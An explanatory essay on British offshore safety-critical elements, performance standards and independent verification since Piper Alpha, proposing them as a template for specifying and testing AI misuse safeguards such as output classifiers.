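# Offshore safety-critical elements and performance standards as a model for AI safeguards

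## How Piper Alpha changed the rules for offshore safety equipment

In British offshore law, a safety and environmental-critical element ("critical element" for short) is a part of an oil or gas installation whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. Examples include fire pumps, gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves. The duty holder, meaning the company that operates a production platform or owns a drilling rig, must list these elements and have an independent verifier examine them. Both can test an element against its performance standard, which is a statement of what the element has to do. The system grew out of the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. It could also be a model for specifying and checking the safeguards on advanced AI systems.

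### The night of 6 July 1988

Occidental ran the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. It was designed for oil, and Occidental later added gas treatment equipment beside the control room and underneath the accommodation. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, describe the evening of the accident using evidence from the public inquiry. At about 21.45, one of two pumps handling condensate (a liquid, mostly propane, that separates from the gas) tripped and would not restart. The operators knew that the other pump was out of service for maintenance but that the work had not begun, so starting it looked reasonable. They did not know that its pressure relief valve was missing. Maintenance staff had removed the valve under a separate permit and almost certainly covered the opening with a blank flange, which leaked. As little as 30 kg of condensate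 escaped, and it exploded at about 22.00.

The protections that should have contained the accident then failed in quick succession. The first explosions badly damaged the control room and disabled the radio room. An emergency shutdown valve on the oil export line appears not to have closed tightly, so oil from two neighbouring platforms flowed back and fed the fire. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the helideck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At 22.20 the heat broke a high-pressure gas line, which initially released about three tonnes of gas a second, and two more gas lines broke in the following hour. The main accommodation block slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. The 167 dead included two crew members of a rescue craft.

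Piper Alpha had an extensive fixed fire protection system, but it put no water on the fire. The pumps could start automatically, but the crew routinely switched them to manual whenever divers were in the sea, because suction at the inlets could injure a diver. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. Other platforms overrode the automatic start only while divers were working close to the inlets. A 1983 audit had recommended that Occidental stop Piper Alpha's practice. On the night of the fire, someone had to reach the pumps to start them, but smoke and fire drove back everyone who tried.

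It is uncertain how much difference the water would have made. Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the pipework enough to prevent or delay the first gas line rupture, after which the platform was beyond saving. But they also note that scale often blocked the spray nozzles, and that the first explosion may have broken the water main. So this one safety system may have had three faults, and someone who inspected only the pumps would have found just one of them, the switch.

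### Certification and prescriptive rules

Britain already had many offshore safety rules in 1988. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces them to an earlier accident, the loss of the drilling rig *Sea Gem* in December 1965, which killed thirteen people. At the time, the government controlled safety only through a clause in the licence to drill, and told companies to follow an industry code that had no legal force. Members of the *Sea Gem* inquiry called for a statutory code, but also warned that generalisations about such a large and complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous". Parliament passed an enabling Act in 1971. Officials took until 1980 to produce the eleven sets of regulations under it, and the rules on well control came last, when some of the largest platforms were already producing.

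One of the eleven, the Construction and Survey Regulations of 1974, created the system of certification. Each installation needed a certificate of fitness, and certifying authorities (government-approved bodies such as Lloyd's Register) surveyed its structure and equipment before issuing one. In November 1990 the energy secretary, John Wakeham, put this work at the equivalent of 450 man-years a year, according to Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates. But such a survey mainly shows whether the installation meets the rules on the day the surveyor comes, so a pump in good working order could pass even if it spent most of the year on manual start.

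The rules behind the certificates were largely prescriptive, meaning that they specified the measures a company had to take, such as installing a certain number of pumps of a given capacity. Under goal-setting rules, a company must achieve a result, such as protecting people from fire, but it chooses the measures and has to show that they are good enough. Britain had already moved towards goal-setting onshore with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Offshore, the Department of Energy applied parts of that Act alongside the older prescriptive rules, a combination that Paterson calls untidy at best and incoherent at worst.

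### The Cullen Report

A week after the disaster the government appointed Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. In his report, published on 12 November 1990, he traced the explosion to failures of communication and management, and found Occidental's senior managers too easily satisfied that all was well. He also criticized the regulator. Department of Energy inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, and Occidental had pleaded guilty after a 1987 death on the platform that involved the same permit system. Yet Cullen judged the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. He thought the inspectors had looked at the platform's condition when they should have examined how the company managed it.

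Cullen made 106 recommendations and the government accepted them all. The first was that the operator of each installation should submit a safety case to the regulator, a document in which the operator argues, with evidence, that the installation's design and operation are safe. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, and replacing prescriptive regulations with goal-setting ones as far as possible. He expected that some detailed prescription would still be needed.

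He had two main arguments against prescriptive rules, according to Paterson. Detailed rules encourage a compliance mentality, in which a company checks itself against the list and stops thinking about its own platform. Rules written item by item also deal badly with dangers that arise from interactions between components, such as those that destroyed Piper Alpha. Macleod and Richardson add that nobody addresses a practice that no rule covers.

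A real objection to goal-setting is that it leaves the detail to the company that profits from the operation and usually knows more than the regulator. Paterson reports legal scholar Rena Steinzor's argument that BP's familiarity with safety cases in the North Sea contributed to the attitude to risk behind its 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. Paterson himself thinks the approach is basically sound but needs improvement. Much depends on how hard the regulator and the verifier challenge the safety case, which is otherwise only the company's opinion of itself.

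HSE responded by making acceptance of the safety case a condition of operating. Tony Barrell, who ran its new offshore division, defended this in 1992 against the complaint that it went further than the rules for onshore plants. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, he pointed out that onshore reports only had to supply information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. It would make no sense for HSE to require that demonstration without judging whether it succeeded.

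### The Regulations from 1992 to 2026

Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and most of the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. They required a safety case for every installation. The original text defined "major accident" but not "safety-critical elements".

That definition came four years later, with the Offshore Installations and Wells (Design and Construction, etc.) Regulations 1996. A schedule to them, *Modification of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, added the term and the duty to have independent and competent people examine the elements. The official *Explanatory Note* also describes the change as the addition of a verification scheme for safety-critical elements. Verification replaced certification under the 1974 rules over a transition period, since the new duties did not apply to an installation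 while those rules remained in force for it. Responsibility also moved to the duty holder, who now had to work out which equipment mattered on its own platform and invite an independent person to comment on the list.

The fire and explosion regulations of 1995 matter most for performance standards. New Safety Case Regulations, dated 2005, took effect on 6 April 2006. HSE had found that the 1992 version created a lot of paperwork and that each compulsory resubmission of the safety case, every three years, brought less improvement than the last. The 2005 Regulations replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years.

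The rules changed again after April 2010, when the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the *Deepwater Horizon* rig and causing an enormous oil spill. The European Union responded with Directive 2013/30/EU on the safety of offshore oil and gas operations. Britain implemented it through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, in force since 19 July 2015. The 2005 Regulations now apply only to internal waters such as estuaries. In its 2020 statutory review, HSE recommended keeping the 2015 Regulations.

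Amending regulations made in 2026 extended the rules beyond oil and gas to offshore carbon capture and storage and offshore hydrogen production. HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* gives the date of the change as 6 April 2026. Companies in both industries must now produce safety cases.

### What the 2015 Regulations require

Everything in the scheme hangs on the definition of a major accident. It has five parts:

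- a fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures people on the installation or working in connection with it, or has a significant potential to do so;
- major damage to the structure or its plant, or a loss of stability, with the same actual or potential consequences;
- the failure of life support for divers, the detachment of a diving bell, or the trapping of a diver in a bell or other subsea chamber;
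- any other event arising from work that involves death or serious injury to five or more people;
- a major environmental incident that results from any of these except the diving accidents.

The words about potential were added after 1992. Under the original definition, a fire or gas release counted only if it involved death or serious injury, but now a large gas leak that does not ignite can count too. Loss of well control and environmental harm were also added, which explains the longer name, "safety *and environmental*-critical elements".

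A critical element is any part of an installation or its plant whose failure "could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident", or that is intended at least partly to prevent a major accident or limit its effect. A pipe full of high-pressure gas meets the first test, and a fire pump meets the second. The definition has expressly included computer programs since 1996, so the software that controls when a gas alarm closes a valve is a critical element, as is the valve itself.

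Regulation 16 covers the content of the safety case. The duty holder must include enough detail to demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to secure compliance with the law and to manage contractors;
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified every hazard with the potential to cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them, including the choice and deployment of critical elements.

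"Suitable" here refers back to the general law on safety at work, which requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. Barrell explained that phrase as weighing the risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it. The duty holder may decline a measure only if it can prove that these are out of proportion to the risk.

Under Regulation 17, nobody may operate a production installation in the waters the Regulations cover until the operator has prepared a safety case, sent it to the regulator at least six months beforehand (or less if the regulator allows), and had it accepted. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State, while for carbon storage and hydrogen it is HSE alone.

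### Where performance standards come from

The law does not demand a performance standard for every critical element, though people in the industry speak as though it did. Regulation 9 of the 2015 Regulations, which creates the duty to have critical elements verified, does not contain the phrase "performance standard". It requires the duty holder to ensure that the elements are "suitable" and remain "in good repair and condition", but does not specify what would make a particular pump suitable.

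The idea of performance standards goes back to Cullen. He wanted each operator's safety management system to set out its objectives, how to achieve them, the performance standard to be met and how to monitor it, as Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported at the time. The 1992 Regulations then used the phrase narrowly. Three of their schedules called for "a statement of performance standards" in the safety case, each time straight after the paragraph on protecting people in an emergency, for example in a temporary refuge. Schedule 3 of the 2005 Regulations no longer has that statement between the paragraph on the refuge and the design specification.

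By then the main duty to set performance standards was in the *Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations 1995* (PFEER). Regulation 5 requires the duty holder to carry out an assessment, which includes establishing "appropriate standards of performance" for anything provided to secure evacuation, escape, recovery and rescue, or otherwise to protect people from a major accident involving fire or explosion. The duty holder must keep a record of the assessment. The duty holder also chooses the standards, in keeping with the goal-setting approach.

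The shorter phrase "performance standard" comes from the regulator's commentary. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016) combines an approved code of practice with guidance, and it defines the term in the guidance, which companies are free not to follow. HSE adds there that changing a measure or its performance standard, even to improve it, may be a reason to repeat the whole assessment. HSE's guide to the 2015 Regulations, *Guidance on Regulations* (2015), usually known as L154, is also guidance. HSE can use it to advise companies to write performance standards for all their critical elements, but not to create a legal duty that the Regulations leave out.

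The clearest duty covers fire, explosion and escape, but the list of critical elements is wider. For example, the ballast controls that keep a floating rig upright are a critical element because a loss of stability can be a major accident, but they are not a measure against fire or a means of escape. Regulation 9 requires them to be suitable. It is hard to see how a duty holder could show that they are, or how a verifier could check, without a written statement of what the controls have to do. Regulation 9 also provides for the verifier to examine any specification or standard relating to an element, so such a document would be part of the scheme once it exists.

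An AI safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing or aiding serious harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, using a classifier to block them, or banning the accounts of people who keep trying. The comparison with offshore equipment is only an analogy. But a developer can have all three measures in place without knowing whether they would work when needed, much as Occidental did with its fire pumps on Piper Alpha. That is a reason to list each safeguard, set a standard for it, and have someone independent test it.

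## Stating what a safeguard must do

### From hazards to critical elements

An offshore company decides which equipment is critical by starting from the accidents it could have. The safety engineer Worth describes the usual four steps in *SECEs* (the industry's abbreviation for safety and environmental-critical elements). First, the company identifies its major accident hazards, such as gas under high pressure. Second, it identifies the barriers, which are anything that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the harm. Third, it lists the hardware and software barriers as critical elements and writes a performance standard for each. Fourth, it maintains and tests the elements against those standards and has the verifier examine them.

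Engineers often do the second step on a bow-tie diagram. The centre of the diagram shows the moment when the company loses control of the hazard, for example when gas escapes from a pipe. Lines lead to it from each possible cause on the left, such as corrosion or a fitting left open after maintenance. Other lines lead from it to the possible outcomes on the right, such as an explosion or a fire that reaches the accommodation. The engineers place each barrier on the line it interrupts, so corrosion inspection goes on the left, while gas detectors, shutdown valves and fire pumps go on the right. A line with only one barrier, or none, is easy to spot, but it is harder to see that two barriers depend on the same power supply, because they appear as separate boxes.

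The list of critical elements excludes some barriers. A permit system for maintenance work is a barrier, but it consists of people following a procedure, and the legal definition covers only hardware and software. Worth notes that the length of the list also depends on the company's philosophy: one company might list its whole firewater system as a single element, while another lists the pumps and the pipework separately.

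### The five headings of a performance standard

The usual format for a performance standard has five headings: functionality, availability, reliability, survivability and interaction, or FARSI for short. Step Change in Safety, a body that represents offshore employers, workers and the regulator, recommends it in its guidance. Richardson and Bowker, in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide – Three Years On*, define the headings and describe how companies use them. Both are engineers at Atkins, a consultancy that writes performance standards for offshore companies. For a fire pump, the headings work like this:

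- **Functionality** is what the element has to do. The pump must deliver a stated flow of water at a stated pressure.
- **Availability** is the proportion of time for which the element is ready to work. A pump that mechanics have taken apart is unavailable.
- **Reliability** is how likely the element is to work when something calls on it. A pump can be in service, with nothing visibly wrong, and still fail to start.
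- **Survivability** is how well the element works once the accident has begun. The pump may have to run after an explosion nearby.
- **Interaction** is how the element depends on other critical elements. The pump needs a signal from the fire detectors to start automatically, and it is useless if the water main is broken.

Availability and reliability are easy to confuse, and a company that measures only one of them can badly misjudge its pump. Suppose that a pump is in service 98% of the time (its availability) and, when in service, starts on 99% of attempts (its reliability). The chance of getting water is then 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, and two-thirds of the failures come from the time out of service. If one in five of the relevant explosions would also wreck the pump, the chance drops to about 78%, compared with the 99% that test starts under normal conditions would have suggested.

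Worth reproduces a real performance standard from about 2019 that requires an emergency shutdown system to complete a full isolation within 60 seconds of detecting the hazard. The standard names one valve as an exception because its control logic includes a two-minute timer. Staff test the requirement by simulating a shutdown and recording how long each valve takes to close.

### Design standards and operational standards

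A fire pump needs one standard for design and another for operation. The design standard specifies the flow and pressure, the engineering codes that apply, the protection for key parts of the system, and the required availability, reliability and survivability. The operational standard sets out how the company makes sure the pump still delivers what the designers specified. Operational tests don't check whether the design figures were correct, so a pump that was too small from the start could pass every one.

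Richardson and Bowker found that some companies thought the design standard needed only a few changes before operations began. Others had carried it over unchanged, in at least one case for several years. The resulting document was unwieldy and full of design data. When the consultants suggested removing the data, companies usually replied that they did not want to lose it. Their worry was reasonable, because the original design documents are often missing and are more likely to be lost when an installation is sold. A company without them may have to argue indirectly that its equipment is adequate, by comparing it with good practice elsewhere.

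The consultants also found standards with little connection to the work on the platform. Some companies had filled in the document with existing maintenance routines, whether or not those routines tested the relevant function. In other cases, verification had no connection to the performance requirements. On visits offshore, the consultants sometimes found it hard to get a copy of the standards. Too often, they write, companies treated producing the document as an end in itself. They prefer a layout that puts each function in a row, with the company's own tests and the verifier's checks beside it, so that gaps are obvious.

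Richardson and Bowker give no counts, so we can't tell how common these faults were, and their firm sells help with fixing them. But the faults are specific and believable, and none is peculiar to pumps. An AI developer could just as easily write a good standard and then run tests unrelated to it.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has proposed a procedure with a similar shape. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deal with misuse safeguards, the technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. There are five steps:

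1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. It can take a rule in its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, and turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Ideally it also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep such people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. Security against theft of the model is outside the procedure.
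3. It collects evidence that the safeguards work. This can come from red teams (people employed to try to defeat a safeguard), from existing sets of test requests, or from automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
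5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so. The institute recommends showing this justification to third parties for criticism.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to use.

Much of this resembles the offshore procedure. Step 1 covers functionality, step 2 produces a list of elements, and step 4 partly serves as an operational standard. But the institute's example requirement, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks, includes no number. Read literally, it allows no failures, and hardly any safeguard could meet it. In practice the developer has to decide how many failures are tolerable. If it waits until step 5, it will already know the test results and will be tempted to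 find them good enough.

### Key control indicators

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that the developer set that number much earlier, preferably before the final training run. Their framework, from the organisation SaferAI, begins with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work.

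Each indicator has a threshold, and each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold that the safeguards must reach if the model reaches the risk threshold. The risk tolerance and the risk threshold together determine the minimum control threshold that keeps the risk within the tolerance. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model to a defined security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot reach the control threshold must pause development until it can.

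For misuse safeguards, they suggest using the score on a jailbreak benchmark or the number of jailbroken interactions per month, though the monthly count will miss any jailbreaks the developer doesn't notice. With either measure, the developer decides how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it, and a single number can measure the combined effect of several safeguards.

The weak point is the link between the control threshold and the risk. An engineer can calculate roughly how much water a given fire needs, but nobody has an equally good way to calculate how much economic damage follows from a 2% jailbreak rate. Campos and colleagues propose to estimate such links by surveying experts and breaking each scenario into steps, but they concede that quantifying them remains challenging. Such a threshold may therefore be precise without being well founded, but it still gives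 outsiders a definite figure to dispute and lets them see if the developer later relaxes it.

### What companies have committed to

AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria derived from the SaferAI framework. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On measurable thresholds for misuse safeguards, no company scored above 10%, the score for a framework that barely acknowledges the subject. None had committed to a threshold such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

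Some companies did better at describing their aims in words. OpenAI scored 75% for setting out three aims: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting access to vetted users. Meta scored 10% because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. Thresholds for protecting a model against theft were also more concrete. Google DeepMind scored 50% for measurable thresholds, largely because it could cite security levels that the research organisation RAND had already defined. Companies might commit to numbers for misuse safeguards more readily if an accepted scale existed for those too.

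Stelling and colleagues also point to clauses that make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors'. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. An offshore operator could not easily justify a lower pressure requirement for its fire pump by pointing to a weaker pump on another platform.

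These scores need some caution because they measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI produced both the benchmark and the scores, and it helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The assessment also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

More recent releases show part of the pairing in practice. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. OpenAI responded with restrictions including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. Crossing a risk threshold therefore led to stronger safeguards, but a list of measures, like a list of critical elements, does not specify how well each one has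 to work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents test results as improvements on an earlier model. Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from red teams, and it is better at avoiding needless refusals. But this comparison cannot show whether either model is safe enough, or whether OpenAI chose a pass mark before testing. Anthropic likewise describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 by reference to an earlier model, and this description gives their function but not a pass mark. They are designed to block the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5, but they treat the search for vulnerabilities in source code differently.

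### Whether AI researchers have borrowed from offshore rules

Direct applications of the offshore scheme to AI are hard to find. Campos and colleagues draw mainly on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the AI Security Institute draws on its own experience of testing models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites safety case guidance from Australia's offshore regulator, but only for the general ideas that developers should update a safety case as new evidence arrives and that risk assessments should feed into it. It does not adopt critical elements or performance standards. A FARSI standard for an AI safeguard is therefore an extrapolation from offshore practice and has no track record.

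Their review does suggest that something similar would be useful. Lee and colleagues examined 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI, and found that acceptance criteria were often vague. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than some baseline, without establishing how safe the baseline was or setting a numerical limit. Lee and colleagues did set a limit in their own case study, of an AI model that helps a human reviewer assess government tenders. The human-AI pair's inconsistency had to stay within 5%, and it was 2.8% on 200 synthetic tenders, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Inconsistency is much easier to measure than resistance to attack, but the case study shows that a developer can write down a pass mark for an AI system.

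### A hypothetical standard for a classifier

Suppose a developer has a model that can give dangerous help with biology. The developer adds a classifier, a separate program that reads each answer and blocks harmful ones before they reach the user. Some products use classifiers in this general way. For example, the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that these two Anthropic products are the same underlying model, except that Fable has added classifiers. The standard below and all its figures are hypothetical.

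| Heading | Requirement | The developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Block answers that give practical help with making a biological weapon, in every language the product supports. Block at most 0.5% of harmless answers about biology. | Run harmful and harmless requests in each language. |
| Availability | Screen answers for at least 99.9% of a 30-day month. | Log every minute in which the model answers without screening. |
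| Reliability | Miss at most 1% of harmful answers, with 95% confidence. | Run 299 independent requests that produce harmful answers, with no miss. |
| Survivability | Meet the same reliability figure after a user has defeated the model's own training to refuse, and during a surge in traffic. | Repeat the reliability test on a model without refusal training, and under heavy load. |
| Interaction | Identify the systems that the classifier depends on, and those that depend on it, such as account bans triggered by its alerts. | Repeat the tests whenever one of these systems changes. |

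The figure of 299 comes from the 1% limit and the 95% confidence level. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful answers catches each one with probability 0.99 and catches *n* independent ones in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at 299 answers, where it is 0.0495. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a miss, so a test with no misses supports a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. To support a limit of 0.1%, the developer would need 2,995 requests with no misses.

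The test can also fail good classifiers. One that misses only 0.5% of harmful answers, half the rate the standard allows, would pass just 22% of the time. The developer could choose a longer test instead, since 473 requests with at most one miss support the same claim, but it has to choose before testing starts. If it runs 299 requests, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473, it gives a bad classifier a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

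The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent and drawn at random from those the claim covers. A set of 299 rewordings of the same question might provide little more evidence than one request. Requests from attackers who adapt to the safeguard are not a random sample either. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

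A classifier with 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the model keeps answering during that time, its answers go out unscreened and the miss rate is 100%. The developer can avoid this by making the model stop answering whenever the classifier stops, much as engineers design many shutdown valves to close when they lose power. Customers would then lose those 43 minutes of service. A good standard would specify whether the model stops or keeps answering when the classifier is down.

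The limit on blocking harmless answers is partly a safety measure. Without it, a classifier that blocked everything would meet the reliability figure. It would also be so annoying that the developer would soon face pressure to loosen it or turn it off, rather as the crew of Piper Alpha turned off the automatic start on the fire pumps.

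## Checking that the safeguard meets its standard

The duty holder does most of the testing of its own critical elements, which the industry calls assurance. An independent verifier makes a second check, called verification. HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, a note for inspectors, states that the duty holder needs a system for checking that each element is in good condition, and that the verifier regularly tests and reviews that system. For example, a platform's crew might start the fire pump every week, while the verifier visits once a year to watch one test and read the records of the others.

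### Who can be a verifier

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require verifiers to be independent and competent. Verifiers are not independent if they would have to judge something they have ever been responsible for, or if anything else might compromise their objectivity. They must also be sufficiently separate from any management system that has been responsible for the equipment. An engineer who designed a platform's deluge system (the pipes and nozzles that spray water on a fire) therefore cannot verify it, even after changing employer. To be competent, verifiers need enough technical knowledge for the job, and a firm of verifiers also needs enough qualified, experienced and independent staff.

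Under this definition, the duty holder can and does choose its own verifier. Potter and Holroyd (2017) explain in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* that the government used to appoint and audit the certifying authorities, whereas the duty holder is now responsible for its verifier's competence. They counted four main verifiers for operating installations, all former certifying authorities. A verifier that raises awkward findings could lose the contract to one of the other three.

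### From the first list to the last inspection

For a production platform, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Before completing the design, the duty holder writes a list of the critical elements and invites the verifier to comment. If the verifier has a reservation, for example that the list omits the generator that powers the fire pumps, the duty holder must make a note of it.
2. Also before completing the design, the duty holder establishes a written verification scheme. The verifier either draws it up or is consulted on it, and the duty holder notes any reservations about this too. The description of the scheme must include the criteria for selecting the verifier.
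3. The duty holder sends the regulator its safety case with a statement that the list of elements and the arrangements for maintaining them are, or will be, suitable. It must consider the verifier's reports and reservations before making this statement.
4. The verifier examines the elements, tests them where appropriate, and examines designs, certificates and work in progress. It then reports its findings to the duty holder, recommends repairs, and points out any failure to follow the scheme.
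5. The duty holder takes appropriate action and makes a note of what it did.
6. The duty holder reviews the scheme as often as necessary and refers material changes to the safety case back to the verifier. The scheme stays in force for as long as the installation exists.

The owner of a mobile drilling rig must complete the first two steps before bringing the rig into the waters that the Regulations cover.

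The duty holder has to record a reservation and consider it, but can still declare the list suitable. Regulation 17 does not require the duty holder to attach the reservation to the safety case. The duty holder keeps the record in its files, with the verifier's reports, at an address the regulator knows. Potter and Holroyd suggest that a formal letter of reservation could count as a significant change to the safety case, which would require the duty holder to resubmit the case.

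### What the regulator checks

The regulator judges the safety case and inspects installations. HSE's guidance to its inspectors on *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* states that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". The duty holder has to show that its arrangements are adequate, but does not have to prove it, and HSE's assessors rely on the document without checking it against the platform. Only inspection can show whether the fire pump offshore matches the one described in the safety case.

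According to the same guidance, the verifier had no legal duties under the 2005 Regulations. If a verifier lacked competence or independence, or the list of elements was incomplete, HSE took action against the duty holder. Inspectors could look at the verifier's work only as part of inspecting the duty holder's arrangements. The 2015 Regulations also require the duty holder to run the scheme. The duty holder has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and someone outside its workforce was at fault.

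The regulator can order changes to a safety case. If it does not accept the duty holder's revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it thinks the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient. The maximum penalty for breaking the Regulations is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

### Key Programme 3

HSE's Key Programme 3, a series of inspections between 2004 and 2007, examined the condition of critical elements. Taf Powell, who ran HSE's Offshore Division, describes the reasons and results in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (Powell, 2008). Many installations had reached or passed the end of their intended life, and companies had cut maintenance during the low oil prices of the 1990s. Equipment failures had killed two people in 2002.

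The programme covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains the scoring. A team of three, usually two specialists from different disciplines and a regulatory inspector, asked the duty holder standard questions. They also recorded tests of individual elements, such as emergency shutdown valves. They scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, green if all was well, and white if they had no evidence. A committee later read the reports and gave each platform one overall colour per topic.

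SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that the plant was in a "poor" physical state at more than half of the sites, and that inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. Powell reports that the main structures, pipes and vessels containing oil and gas were in reasonable order, but that valves and other secondary equipment were in decline. The deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuges, where people shelter from smoke, caused significant concern. All of these had been issues at Piper Alpha.

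Many of the performance standards were also of little use. Some companies applied the same standard to all their installations even though the equipment differed. The standards often lacked acceptance criteria, such as a maximum closing time for a valve, so managers onshore could not tell whether their critical elements met them. Companies also did too little full loop testing, which tests a whole chain, such as from a gas detector to the valve it is supposed to close. A detector and a valve can each pass a separate test while the connection between them is broken.

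By then the verification rules were several years old. Either the verifiers had missed these problems, or they had reported them and the companies had not dealt with them. The inspection scores do not show which happened, but HSE's follow-up work suggests that both did.

### What the 2009 review found

HSE carried out its *KP3 Review* after the responsible minister asked it to check the industry's progress, during a parliamentary debate on 2 July 2008 marking twenty years since Piper Alpha. The equipment had improved, but the industry news site Energy Voice quotes the review as finding "continuing problems with verifying the performance of some safety-critical elements", because nobody could measure the relevant standards effectively. A verifier can watch a pump run, but cannot judge whether it is good enough without a required flow and pressure.

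HSE also found that companies were not making full use of what their verifiers told them, and that some did not share the lessons between parts of the business. It wanted them to integrate verification better into their safety management. Acting on the faults the verifiers had already found would have taken little effort, though better use of the reports might not have helped with faults the verifiers had no way to measure.

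It is much harder to say how many accidents verification prevents. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification of elements* tried to compare verification with what would have happened if certification had continued. It had too little data on costs and could not separate the effect of verification from everything else that had changed, so it relied on interviews instead. After the Macondo blowout, the trade body Oil and Gas UK told Parliament that verification made such an event less likely in British waters. That is plausible, but the evaluation could not measure how much verification reduces the risk.

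### The 2017 inspection pilot

Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for HSE, describe a pilot project to inspect verification itself. They wanted to know whether verifiers had a "line of sight", meaning that they could trace each hazard in the safety case through the critical elements and their performance standards to the tests that the duty holder and the verifier carried out.

A team of specialists read the installation's safety case, performance standards, verification scheme and inspection reports. They looked for two or three potentially disastrous events that the duty holder might be managing badly, preferably ones specific to that installation. They usually met twice to discuss their findings, since a weakness in one engineer's field could matter in another's. Some of them then joined the regular inspector on visits to the verifier and the duty holder, where they asked open-ended questions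 to see how well people understood the equipment.

Potter and Holroyd concluded that verifiers did not always have the up-to-date line of sight they need to judge whether the list of critical elements covers the hazards of a particular installation. Their example is the sinking of the drilling rig *Interocean 2* at around the time of Piper Alpha. The assessment of whether the rig would stay afloat after damage assumed a standard collision with a ship. Instead, the towline failed, shifting cargo sheared off vents on the deck, and water could enter a very large space in the middle of the rig. Someone who checked the rig only against the assessment could have found nothing wrong.

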